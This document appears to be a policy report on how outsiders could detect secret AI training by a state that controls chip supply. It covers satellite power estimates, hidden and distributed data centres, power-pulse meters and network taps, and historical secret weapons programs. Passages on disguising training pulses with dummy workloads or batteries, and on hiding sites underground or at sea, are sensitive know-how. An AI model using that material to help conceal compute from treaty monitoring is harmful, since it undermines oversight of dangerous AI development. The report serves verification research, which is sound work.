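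- Computing power draw = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Total power draw = computing power draw × facility overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies. The facility overhead is usually 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. Suppose a building has 20 chillers that can each remove 2.5 MW of heat, or 50 MW in all. With a cooling overhead of 1.1, its computers draw about 45 MW, and with a facility overhead of 1.4, the whole building draws about 64 MW.

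The number of chips is harder to estimate. 45 MW would run 54,000 H100-equivalents at 0.84 kW each, as at Colossus 2, but only 21,000 at 2.1 kW each, as at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from the owner's known purchases and the date the building opened. Outsiders who found a secret site would not know what chips the owner had bought, and might not know who the owner was.

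Specifications suggest that a site's real cooling capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts, because satellite images don't show how hard the equipment is working. The errors have been smaller in practice, with the model's results falling between 77% and 118% of the reference figures Epoch AI has. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Some of this accuracy comes from the researchers adjusting the model after they saw the reference figures.

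One of the model's best matches is a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. The building has seven cooling towers with two 5.5 m fans each, from which the model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The towers' water flow, given in a permit, implies about 212 MW. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW of power for computing in each building there, so even a correct estimate of cooling capacity can be far above what the computers use.

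Mistaking one kind of equipment for another causes larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, too much for a building of that size. They reduce such errors by comparing sources. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, they compared six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and chose 147 MW.

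Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI hardware, argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. Fan counts have since weakened their claim about power use, but not their claims about the chips. The power estimates are also too imprecise to reveal extra chips at a large declared site. If a site draws 1,000 MW, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 1.4 could be off by 400 MW, nearly enough for a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's.

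The same methods work in China. Epoch AI dates the start of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia to October 2023, when crews cleared the land after an official ceremony. It judged that the first building was running in June 2025, partly because colored streaks appeared over the cooling fans. A satellite records each color at a slightly different moment, so a turning fan leaves a streak. Later images showed vapor above the towers and cars parked outside a second building. Epoch AI could also tell that one of the campus's three zones lacked the cooling that AI chips need.

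These observations are infrequent, though. Epoch AI's record of Omaha has a gap of nearly seven months between October 2025 and May 2026, long enough for a 100-day training run. A government with its own satellites could look more often and probably in more detail, so the United States or China could see at least as much as the public results show.

### What the map leaves out

In November 2025, the map covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered, according to 404 Media. By September 2026 it covered 44%, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for December 3, 2026 is 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because the total depends on how many chips were sold, which is uncertain.

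So a small team has roughly tripled its coverage in a year, while the world's stock of chips was growing fast. But 54% of the 22 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 is about 12 million, enough for about 40 training runs of 10^27 FLOP at once, and today's total is higher.

Most of that computing power is unmapped for innocent reasons. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It also expects to miss obscure sites, especially those below 100 MW, which together could hold a lot of computing power. The 54% therefore doesn't measure how much a state could hide. So many lawful data centers are unmapped that being unmapped is not yet a reason for suspicion.

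The map is also a poor guide to the chance of finding a secret site, because nearly every search began with something that the owner, a local government or a journalist had made public. A covert program would not announce its site, and the state could exempt it from public permits. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. It says that finding even very large ones this way may not be feasible, because their buildings can look too generic. It considers the images most useful for sites of at least 50 to 100 MW.

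Cost also makes the search harder for independent researchers. The cheapest commercial images cost about $15 per square kilometer, so a single pass over 9 million square kilometers, roughly the land area of the United States or China, would cost about $135 million. A government could afford that, but analysts or software would still have to examine every image. The Federation says that automatic detection of data centers is still mostly an idea, partly because data centers are hard to tell from other industrial buildings.

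If the United States were the controlling state, researchers might also lose some of their suppliers of satellite images. Epoch AI buys images from Vantor, an American company that needs a US government license for its satellites. Airbus, Sentinel-2 and SatVu are European, so Washington would have less power over what they photograph and release.

### Underground, underwater and off the grid

Some fairly ordinary data centers are already hard to identify in satellite images. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

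Underground sites are harder to detect because neither the building nor the machines would be visible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that intelligence agencies already have geophysical methods for detecting underground construction from disturbances in the ground. But on their own, these methods may not distinguish a data center from a bunker or a mine. The site would still have to release its heat, and 44 MW would warm a great deal of air or water.

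Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors search known data centers for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips, following the example of IAEA inspectors, who check a nuclear plant's design for themselves. Baker and colleagues also think satellite images would work best alongside inspections of suspect sites.

A site that makes its own electricity would not appear in grid records. *Mechanisms* notes that the US Navy has at least 100 nuclear reactors, with electrical outputs from tens of megawatts to the low hundreds. It concludes that a state could feasibly, though not easily, set up hundreds of megawatts of power in secret for training spread over several sites. A reactor would need no fuel trucks, but it would add to the heat. At a typical efficiency of one-third, a reactor that supplies 44 MW of electricity also releases 88 MW of waste heat. With the heat from the chips, the site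 would give off 132 MW, three times as much as one powered by the grid.

The most detailed research is on undersea data centers. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider a seabed cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents that would draw 150 to 200 MW. They compare the signs of running it with the signs of building and repairing it.

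A running cluster would be hard to detect. In most open coastal water, it would warm the surface by less than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. Satellites have tracked warm water for 100 km from a South Korean nuclear plant, but that plant generates about 5,900 MW and releases its water at the surface. The HotSat-2 satellite lacks the pair of infrared channels that scientists use to correct sea temperatures for moisture in the air, so it would not solve the problem. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers from 5 to 20 km away, but that range is within the 22 km of territorial sea where a state can keep foreign ships under watch. Wind farms, ships and pumping stations also hum at the same frequency.

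Construction would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the heavy power cables that such a cluster needs. These ships carry transponders that report their position, and a ship that switches its transponder off can attract attention if radar satellites detect it. Repairs would give searchers more chances to notice the cluster. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. An undersea cluster would need frequent visits or a lot of spare equipment.

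Teague and colleagues conclude that a state is more likely to build underground or in what looks like an ordinary industrial building than underwater. They think sites on land would be easier to build unnoticed but perhaps easier to detect once running. Thermal images therefore matter more on land than at sea.

Searchers can't watch the construction of a site that was finished before anyone became suspicious, but archived satellite images partly make up for this. Sentinel-2 has photographed most of the world's land every few days for years, so analysts who suspect a particular address can look back to see when the building went up and how large the excavation was.

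### One hidden site among 10,000

Even a good detection method produces many false leads when its target is rare. Suppose a country has 10,000 industrial sites large enough to check, and one is a hidden data center. Suppose also, for illustration, that a test combining images, heat and power data flags a hidden data center 90% of the time and wrongly flags an ordinary site 2% of the time. The test would then wrongly flag about 200 ordinary sites.

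- Expected real finds: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9
- Expected false leads: 9,999 × 0.02 ≈ 200
- Chance that a flagged site is the hidden one: 0.9 ÷ 200.9 ≈ 0.4%

Outsiders would have about 200 false leads for each real one. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites the precedent of 18 inspections a year in US–Russian nuclear arms control. At that rate, inspecting 200 sites would take about 11 years.

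A second test of the flagged sites helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first test's. The table uses the same assumed error rates for every test.

| Tests passed | Chance the hidden site is still on the list | Ordinary sites still on the list |
|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 200 |
| Two | 81% | 4 |
| Three | 73% | 0.08 |

After two tests, inspectors could visit every remaining site in about three months. But each test adds to the chance of discarding the hidden site, which reaches 27% after three. Extra tests also help less if the same ordinary sites tend to pass each one. A bitcoin mine, for example, could pass all three because it has fans, heat and a large power supply. If half of the ordinary sites that pass the first test also pass the second, 100 false leads remain after two tests instead of four.

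Searchers get fewer false leads if they start with fewer sites. If an informant names a province with 100 candidate sites, the first test produces only two false leads. Power draw also narrows the list, because many industrial sites draw a few megawatts but few draw 440 MW, the power needed for a 10^27 FLOP run on H100s. The chip count can help searchers even when it can't prove a violation. If outsiders believe that 200,000 H100s are missing, they know to look for about 300 MW, at one site or several.

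A register of declared sites would remove another group of false leads. The estimate of about 500 data centers above 10 MW dates from 2023, when most data centers did little or no AI work. In satellite images, many of these would look like possible AI sites. Under a treaty with a complete register, searchers could set aside the declared sites and concentrate on the rest, but they would then miss a program hidden at a declared site.

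### Training at several sites

These thresholds depend on searchers knowing how large a site to look for, but a developer can split a training run among several smaller sites through distributed training. In the simplest version, every site holds a copy of the model and works on a different share of the data. Each site calculates how the model's numbers should change, then the sites combine their results over a network and all make the same change before moving on to the next batch.

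The sites have to exchange a huge amount of information very often, and expensive chips sit idle if the exchange takes too long. Epoch AI worked through a design for a 10 GW training run to see whether this would be a serious obstacle. The run would use 23 data centers in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity, linked by 4,800 km of optical fiber.

The run would perform 5×10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, a hundred times as much as Grok 4's training run. The sites would process each batch in just under five seconds and make about 1.8 million updates. The main constraint is the amount of data the sites must exchange, since light takes only 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km through fiber. Epoch AI would solve this by installing enough fiber to complete each exchange in under a quarter of a second. Even if the chips were idle during the exchanges, the run would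 take only about five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

This design addresses a shortage of electricity but would do little for secrecy. Each power plant has 300 to 800 MW to spare, so every site would be well above the 50 to 100 MW at which satellite images work best. Searchers could notice 23 large construction projects instead of one, as well as thousands of kilometers of new cable, which would require permits in several states.

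Smaller sites are more worrying because they are harder to detect. A 440 MW training run divided equally among ten sites would need 44 MW at each, below the range where the Federation considers satellite images most useful. According to *Mechanisms*, a site with 5,000 H100s uses about 6 MW, as much electricity as some 5,500 American homes, which is probably too little for power monitoring to find. Partly for this reason, *Mechanisms* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for data centers.

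Splitting training across more sites gives searchers more chances to find one. If each of ten sites has an independent 10% chance of discovery in a year, the chance that searchers find at least one is 65%. If the chance per site is only 3%, it falls to 26%. Distributed training therefore protects a program only if small sites are much harder to find than large ones. The thresholds for satellites and power monitoring suggest that they are. Finding one site may also not reveal the others.

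Rahman finds that distributed training could break existing and proposed limits on training even if every site were too small to require registration. The paper's main recommendation is to combine several countermeasures, none of which depends on seeing a site from above:

| Countermeasure | Against private developers | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
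| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Registration limits based on memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low |

A chip registry is useful because distributed training is less efficient and so needs more chips in total. If many registered chips stopped reporting their location at once, that would be a warning. However, a secret program could use older chips, most of which can't report their location. If the registration rules counted memory as well as speed, they would cover more clusters, and a hidden network would have to be larger and more expensive.

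A larger network also needs more people to buy, install and repair its equipment, and any of them could report it. But Rahman rates whistleblower programs low against states, because one country's program can't easily reach people inside another country's secret project.

An inspection of one site may turn up records or equipment that point to the others. But some forms of distributed training can continue after losing a site, so Rahman recommends coordinated inspections of all the suspected sites.

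Rahman also recommends ordinary intelligence work, such as tracing payments and purchases. Outsiders can easily detect spending on this scale by a private company in a market economy. A state that controls the chip supply doesn't have to buy its chips that way, so outsiders would more likely have to learn about them from foreign suppliers or someone inside the program.

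## Whether outsiders can tell what a known data center is doing

Searching for hidden sites won't help if the controlling state trains its model at a known one. Baker and colleagues therefore divide undeclared use into two problems. A state may own an undeclared cluster, either standalone or inside a known data center. Or it may use a declared cluster, with every chip registered, for some work that it doesn't report. Owners can also report the work falsely, for example by describing a training run as inference.

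The second problem, telling what a known data center is doing, matters more when monitoring a state that controls the chip supply than when monitoring a smuggler, because the state can run large sites openly and lawfully. It is also harder to solve, because outsiders have to account for how the chips are used over time, and even a small share of that use may be enough to train a model. A 10^26 FLOP training run spread over 100 days would use about 2% of the computing power at Colossus 2, so outsiders could know that the site mostly serves users and still miss the run.

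### The pulse of a training run

The best clue from a distance is a data center's power use. During training, its chips alternate between computing and exchanging results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, includes power readings from a large training job. The chips draw close to their maximum power while computing and can fall close to idle while exchanging data. The cycle may repeat every second or less, or only every few tens of seconds. Most of the variation in the published readings was between 0.2 and 3 Hz (cycles per second).

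Tens of thousands of chips do this in step, so the power draw of the whole site pulses. According to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply to absorb these swings, an H100's power falls by 80% almost instantly when it stops to communicate. If every 700-watt chip in a run did this at once, the swing would be:

- 10^26 FLOP run: 29,000 × 0.7 kW × 0.8 ≈ 16 MW
- 10^27 FLOP run: 290,000 × 0.7 kW × 0.8 ≈ 162 MW

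Inference may involve smaller groups of synchronized servers than training does, which would produce smaller swings in power demand, as Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*.

The local utility is in the best position to measure the pulse, but its ordinary control system is too slow, updating only every one to five seconds. Many utilities also have phasor measurement units, grid sensors that typically report 30 to 120 times a second. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) finds that these work well from about 0.1 to 2 Hz, which covers much of the training pulse. At higher frequencies their readings can be wrong. In October 2024, sensors at a Texas cryptocurrency site showed a 25 MW swing at 7.5 Hz, while a faster recorder showed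 that it was 50 MW at 23 Hz. The site was not training AI, so a pulse alone doesn't prove that training is under way.

In the United States, this kind of monitoring will likely improve for reasons unrelated to AI treaties. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, issued an alert in May 2026 after seeing large computing loads oscillate within seconds. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), the alert requires seven actions and covers instrumentation. But a state that controls the chip supply could keep the instrument readings secret, as it could ordinary grid records.

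A foreign agency might try to detect the pulse from elsewhere on the same grid, since large oscillations can travel far. But Krajacic and colleagues show that a load's effect on the grid depends on its location and on whether it pulses at one of the grid's natural frequencies. The agency would also have to distinguish the secret training run from every lawful AI site pulsing at a similar rate.

### Batteries, heat and network traffic

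Even the utility may not see the power swings from training, because grid operators want data centers to remove them. Large swings can damage generators and destabilize the grid. Chatterjee and colleagues list several proposed limits. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, would forbid repeated changes of more than 10 MW within five seconds, and the American Transmission Company would set a limit of 25 MW. The 16 MW swing from a 10^26 run would exceed the Texas limit, and the 162 MW swing would exceed both.

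Owners therefore have an ordinary reason to smooth their power use. They can give chips dummy calculations during the pauses, set a minimum power level in the chips, or install batteries that charge during the pauses and discharge during the computing. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining batteries in the racks with smoothing at the chips. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that dummy calculations removed the training pulses from a large cluster's power draw and slowed the work by less than 3%. With *EasyRider*'s design, the power drawn from the grid would change gradually, over tens of seconds. A smooth load is therefore not suspicious, and it doesn't rule out training.

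Thermal images can't replace the electrical signal, because satellites take pictures only occasionally and the cooling system evens out changes that last a second. Heat could at most reveal a longer pattern. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a fairly steady load that lasts from days to months, while inference varies at random. If a site gave off the same heat day and night, that would hint at training. But a company that serves customers in every time zone or runs bulk jobs overnight might produce the same pattern.

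Outsiders can also learn little from network traffic. The exchanges between chips would be the most revealing, but they stay inside the building unless a training run is split among several sites. An intelligence agency might intercept the traffic entering and leaving the building, which would include any questions from users and the answers sent back. However, text takes up very little space. If 29,000 H100s each produced 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second, at four bytes per token, they would together send about 0.9 gigabits a second, roughly what a fast home connection can carry. Low traffic would therefore be consistent with inference, and even a site with high traffic could be using some of its chips for training. A classified site might also have no internet connection, whatever its chips were doing.

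### A meter inside the fence

Outsiders could learn more by installing their own power meter. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector that needs only a meter on a site's power supply. It works in four steps:

1. The meter records the site's power draw for five minutes.
2. Software cuts the recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each rhythm between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
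3. It searches for a strong rhythm that continues from piece to piece, allowing for slow drift as chips overheat or network links slow down.
4. It raises an alarm if the rhythm's score is above a threshold that ordinary inference would cross only 1% of the time.

The score for a possible path through the *N* pieces is

V = (1/N) × (sum of strengths − sum of jumps)

Strength is the logarithm of how far a rhythm is above the typical level in that piece. A jump is the change in frequency from one piece to the next, measured in steps of 1/16 Hz. The software uses the path with the highest score. A drifting training pulse scores well because it stays strong and its frequency changes little between pieces, while the random ups and downs of inference don't form such a path.

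On simulated data, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs whose operators did not try to hide them. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averaging, detection fell to 32%. The rack sensors described in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* average over one second, so an owner's existing logs might be useless for detection even if handed over.

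A 1% false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day at each site, since a day contains 288 five-minute windows. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined a day's results into one test with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. They tried eight ways an operator might disguise the pulse. The most effective evaded the day-long test in 13% of runs, but in experiments with a small model it required 93% more computing to reach the same result. With that increase, a 10^26 run would need about 56,000 H100s instead of 29,000, which would make the program easier to detect by counting chips.

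Batteries that remove only part of the pulse may not hide it from the meter either. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) cites an estimate that one common type of battery system can offset only 40–60% of the fluctuations. In the simulations, removing half of the signal near the pulse's frequency reduced detection by at most two percentage points. A battery large enough to flatten the load would hide the pulse from a meter at the site's boundary. Inspectors could then put a meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training, but they would need to go further into the site to do so.

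The meter detects a rhythm, and bulk inference or another repetitive job can produce a similar one. If the site may lawfully do some small training runs, the meter also can't distinguish an approved run from a banned one. Kimpson and colleagues tested cases where the main training run used as little as 20% of a site's AI load. At Colossus 2, that would be about 295,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a 10^27 run in 100 days. Their results don't show whether a meter for the whole site would detect a 10^26 run that used only 2% of the AI load, so inspectors might need a separate meter for each hall or row.

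### Checking the work itself

Power readings can suggest that a site is training, but not which model it is training or on what data. To check that, outsiders need records of the computation. Cankaya (2026) describes one way to get them in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft published by MIRI. The design is for rival states that don't trust each other's chips:

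1. Devices called network taps copy the data passing through the site's cables. They reduce each stretch of data to a hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if the data changed.
2. The inspectors receive only the hashes, so they learn nothing about the models or users. The owner stores the data.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random. The owner must put the matching data into a secure facility that is cut off from outside networks.
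4. Computers there re-run the work and check that it matches what the owner declared. Only a result in an agreed format leaves the facility.

Random samples can be enough because a state that wants to keep its program secret must pass every check. If a hidden run accounts for a fraction *f* of the records, the chance that *n* samples include some of it is 1 − (1 − f)^n. A run that used 2% of Colossus 2's chips would have a 95% chance of appearing in 150 samples. This assumes that the run's share of the records matches its share of the chips, that re-running the samples exposes every false record, and that the taps cover every cable.

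Inspectors therefore need physical control as well. Tamper-evident seals can show that someone has opened a device, but Cankaya doubts that seals alone will soon be enough against a highly capable state. The design adds random inspections of the system's parts, and cameras, sensors or guards while it is running.

Chips could also record their own work. Baker and colleagues think that this could eventually leave the smallest margin for error, but outsiders would have to trust the chips, which is close to trusting the suspect if the suspect controls the chip supply. Cankaya's design avoids this problem by having each side rely only on processors made in its own country. Simple processors can do hashing and comparing, but re-running samples from a large model requires AI chips, and a country shut out of the supply chain might have few of them.

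### How far the tools have come

In late 2026, the tools for reading workloads are still prototypes, simulations and designs.

| Tool | Where it has to be | How far it has come |
|---|---|---|
| Fast current probe | On a chip's power cables | Told training from other work with 97% accuracy on real hardware |
| Chip activity readings | In the chip | 98.2% accuracy, but 43–87% on the hardest disguised workloads |
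| Site power meter | On the site's power supply | Simulated data only |
| Network taps and re-running | On the site's data cables | A pilot system on one rack |
| Secure records kept by chips | In the chip | Chipmakers offer some of the security features, but these are probably hackable |

The first two results come from 2026 hardware tests that Kimpson and colleagues cite. Neither result came from a meter for a whole data center. Kimpson and colleagues plan to test their own detector on real training across many chips, but do not yet have the equipment. The hardware engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot of taps and re-running, which uses Nvidia H200s, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

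The field is also small. About 40 people came to the first workshop of its kind on verifying AI treaties, according to Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. A broader event in May 2026 drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

According to Baker and colleagues, developers still lack important parts such as tamper-proof enclosures for servers, small computing clusters that both sides can secure, and reliable ways to confirm from tapped traffic that a cluster ran only its declared work. The researchers also want better estimates of how much power a declared job should use, so that inspectors can notice extra work. They expect that a determined state could get around the technical tools until these problems are much closer to being solved.

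Even a working system would need rules for handling errors. Cankaya expects it to screen millions of workloads a day. If a hardware fault spoiled one check in a million, inspectors would face several unexplained failures every day. A cheating state could pass off a real violation as one of these faults, and a nervous rival could suspect cheating where there was none. Cankaya cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence. Before the system starts, both sides would have to agree on how to investigate a failed check and decide whether it was an accident.

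### What a refusal would reveal

Every tool in the table needs the site owner's cooperation, or at least equipment inside the site. If the controlling state exempts its own data centers, other governments may still be able to map the buildings and estimate their power use, but they would have no reliable way to tell whether the chips were training a banned model.

The state's refusal to let inspectors in could itself be evidence of secret training. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could presume a violation when a state won't cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that a treaty could make refusal a violation. A refusal is weaker evidence of secret training if innocent states would often refuse too.

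Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders think there is a 10% chance that a site is doing banned training, and that a cheating state would refuse access 95% of the time. The table shows how a refusal should change the 10% estimate.

| How often an innocent state would refuse | Chance of banned training after a refusal |
|---|---|
| 5% | 68% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 70% | 13% |

The last row may be the most realistic for a military or intelligence site. Its owner would want to protect secret data and methods whether or not it was training a banned model, so a refusal would barely change the estimate. Most states would not risk a confrontation with the country that supplies their chips over a 13% chance.

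If the exemption has been in the rules from the start, outsiders may learn nothing, because they have no right to request access and the state never has to refuse it. A state that had allowed monitoring and then stopped it at some sites would give outsiders more reason for suspicion, especially if it offered no explanation specific to those sites.

Better tools would make a refusal more revealing even before anyone installed them. If network taps could check workloads without exposing secrets, an innocent state would have less reason to reject them. Outsiders could also start by asking for less, such as a sealed meter on the power supply. The meter would show how much electricity the site used and something about how that use varied over time, but it wouldn't reveal any model, data or code. A controlling state could still object that the meter exposed military activity. But if it refused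 one at an ordinary commercial data center, the first row of the table would be a better guide than the last.

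## What spies, defectors and inspectors have found in past secret programs

If a state that controls the supply of AI chips keeps meters and inspectors out of its data centers, other governments have to rely on spies, defectors, informants and the analysts who piece their reports together. Several states have run large weapons programs in secret, and the ways outsiders found them give some idea of how well this works.

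| Program | Staff | How long it stayed hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About 125,000 at its peak | Three years from the public, much less from Moscow | Soviet spies, then the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 |
| Soviet biological weapons | Over 40,000, by one estimate | 14 years after the ban took effect | A defector in 1989 |
| Iraq's nuclear program | Thousands | About nine years | Defeat in the 1991 Gulf War |
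| Iran's plant at Natanz | No reliable public figure | About two years of construction | An exile group in 2002 |
| Iran's plant at Fordow | No reliable public figure | Two to three years from the public | Western intelligence, announced in 2009 |
| Syria's reactor at Al Kibar | No reliable public figure | About six years | Photographs that Israel obtained in 2007 |

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion, and most of its workers did not know what they were making. The American public and most of Congress learned of it only when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima, although a few congressional leaders had helped to hide the money in the budget. Truman had asked about a large plant in Washington State in 1943, as a senator investigating war spending, but he dropped the inquiry when the Secretary of War asked him to.

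The United States kept its atomic bomb project secret from voters, most legislators and Germany, but not from the Soviet Union, an ally with agents in the laboratory. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, separately passed Moscow details of the bomb's design. German scientists thought they were ahead, and some of those in British custody at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima. American officials had overestimated Germany's own bomb project, which had never got far.

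### The depositary that broke the treaty

The Soviet biological weapons program is the closest precedent for a controlling state that cheats. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. The Soviet Union was one of its three depositaries, along with the United States and Britain. A depositary keeps the official text and records which states have joined, but it does not inspect anyone. The Soviet Union therefore had much less power under this treaty than a state in charge of AI chips and inspections would have.

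The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, testimony to the US Congress, recounts that Britain's draft would have banned research and provided for on-site verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons program. The United States had just given up its biological weapons, which may have made cheating more attractive, since a secret Soviet program would have no rival.

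The expanded program had 40 to 50 facilities under the ministries of defense, agriculture and health and under Biopreparat, which was civilian in name only. An estimate published by the Federation of American Scientists puts the staff at more than 40,000, including 9,000 scientists.

Slides from the University of Maryland (2013) describe the program's layers of cover stories. The first was that an institute did civilian work, and about 15% of its work really was civilian. Behind that was a second story, that the institute was developing defenses against biological attack. Only staff with the highest clearance were officially told that the purpose was to make weapons. At Vector, the main institute for viruses, 30 of the 4,200 employees had that clearance. Many others probably guessed. One senior scientist said that only a very naive person could have failed to understand the work. Managers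 at the military institutes told their scientists that the United States was breaking the treaty too, which gave anyone with doubts a reason to keep quiet.

The clearest physical evidence came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military microbiology facility. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence analysts quickly rejected that explanation, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. The Carter and Reagan administrations complained to Moscow six or seven times, and Soviet diplomats replied that the complaints were damaging the treaty. In April 1988, three Soviet health officials came to Washington to discuss the outbreak at a public scientific meeting, according to *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak* (Einsel, 1988), a report to the CIA's deputy director.

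Strong public proof came 15 years after the outbreak, when the Soviet Union no longer existed. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) mapped the victims and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the facility. Livestock had died farther along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak.

A defector exposed the program itself. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its main institutes, fled to Britain. The Federation of American Scientists reports that he revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. The full scale became clear only after Biopreparat's deputy director, Ken Alibek, defected in 1992, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

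The American and British governments did not publish what Pasechnik told them. They were anxious not to weaken the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and assured Moscow that they wanted to settle the matter quietly. Between May 1990 and July 1991, their leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as 15 times to close the program. Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Newspapers did not name Pasechnik until 1994. Foreign governments can therefore detect a violation without telling the public, especially when they need something else from the violator.

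The secrecy also worked inside the Soviet government. The University of Maryland slides list only four people at the top who knew everything, and military officials habitually lied even to the Politburo. When Alibek brought the deputy foreign minister a draft of an official denial in 1990, the deputy minister told him he knew none of it was true, though the ministry still had to defend it.

The prospect of inspections changed the program without ending it. In November 1986 the Politburo began to discuss destroying the stockpile because it expected foreign visits under a planned chemical weapons treaty, but it meant to keep the research. Inspectors arriving a few years later would have found fewer weapons and a program that could make more.

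Visits began in 1991, and Soviet officials lied about what the visitors saw. Under American pressure, the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, publicly admitted the program in 1992 and promised access to military sites. A minister told the UK Parliament that American and British officials visited four facilities in October 1993 and January 1994. Russian negotiators then demanded access to American military laboratories overseas, and wanted every rule and definition settled before anyone entered a Russian military site. The talks ended in 1996. Russia's three main military laboratories in this field were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

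Western governments had underestimated the program's size, but they also overestimated parts of it. The Reagan administration accused Moscow of using fungal toxins, which the program never produced. Leitenberg found no evidence for later reports of germ warheads on intercontinental missiles. Nobody outside Russia knows under what circumstances the Soviet military meant to use its biological weapons. Zilinskas (2016) adds in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the official documents remain secret and that senior Russian officials have gone back to calling the program defensive. Zilinskas and Leitenberg wrote the main history of the program together, largely from interviews with former Biopreparat staff, so their accounts are not independent of each other.

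### Iraq, Iran and Syria under inspection

Unlike the biological treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has inspectors, but Iraq still violated it. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear center, but they checked only what Iraq had declared, and some of the secret work took place elsewhere on the same site.

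Iraq's secret nuclear program came to light after the country lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to accept much more intrusive inspections. A defector described the secret work to American officials, and inspectors photographed trucks carrying equipment away. American planners had two nuclear targets on their list when the war began, but inspectors eventually found more than 20 sites. Analysts had also overlooked Iraq's main enrichment method, which used huge electromagnets, partly because the United States had abandoned it as inefficient after the Second World War. Outsiders who look only for the newest AI chips could make a similar mistake. In 2003 the United States and Britain overestimated Iraq's weapons programs, and went to war over ones that no longer existed.

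Iran built its enrichment plant at Natanz partly underground. An exile group revealed the site in August 2002, describing it as a plant for making nuclear fuel. That December, independent analysts identified it as an enrichment plant with the help of satellite images. In 2003 the IAEA reported that Iran had been working on enrichment in secret for 18 years. Although outsiders had found the plant fairly quickly, they had discovered the program very late.

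Fordow, Iran's second enrichment plant, has room for about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It is inside a mountain, which helps protect it from bombs but did not keep it secret. American, British and French intelligence had watched it for some time before their leaders announced it in September 2009. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant a few days earlier, apparently because it knew that others had found it.

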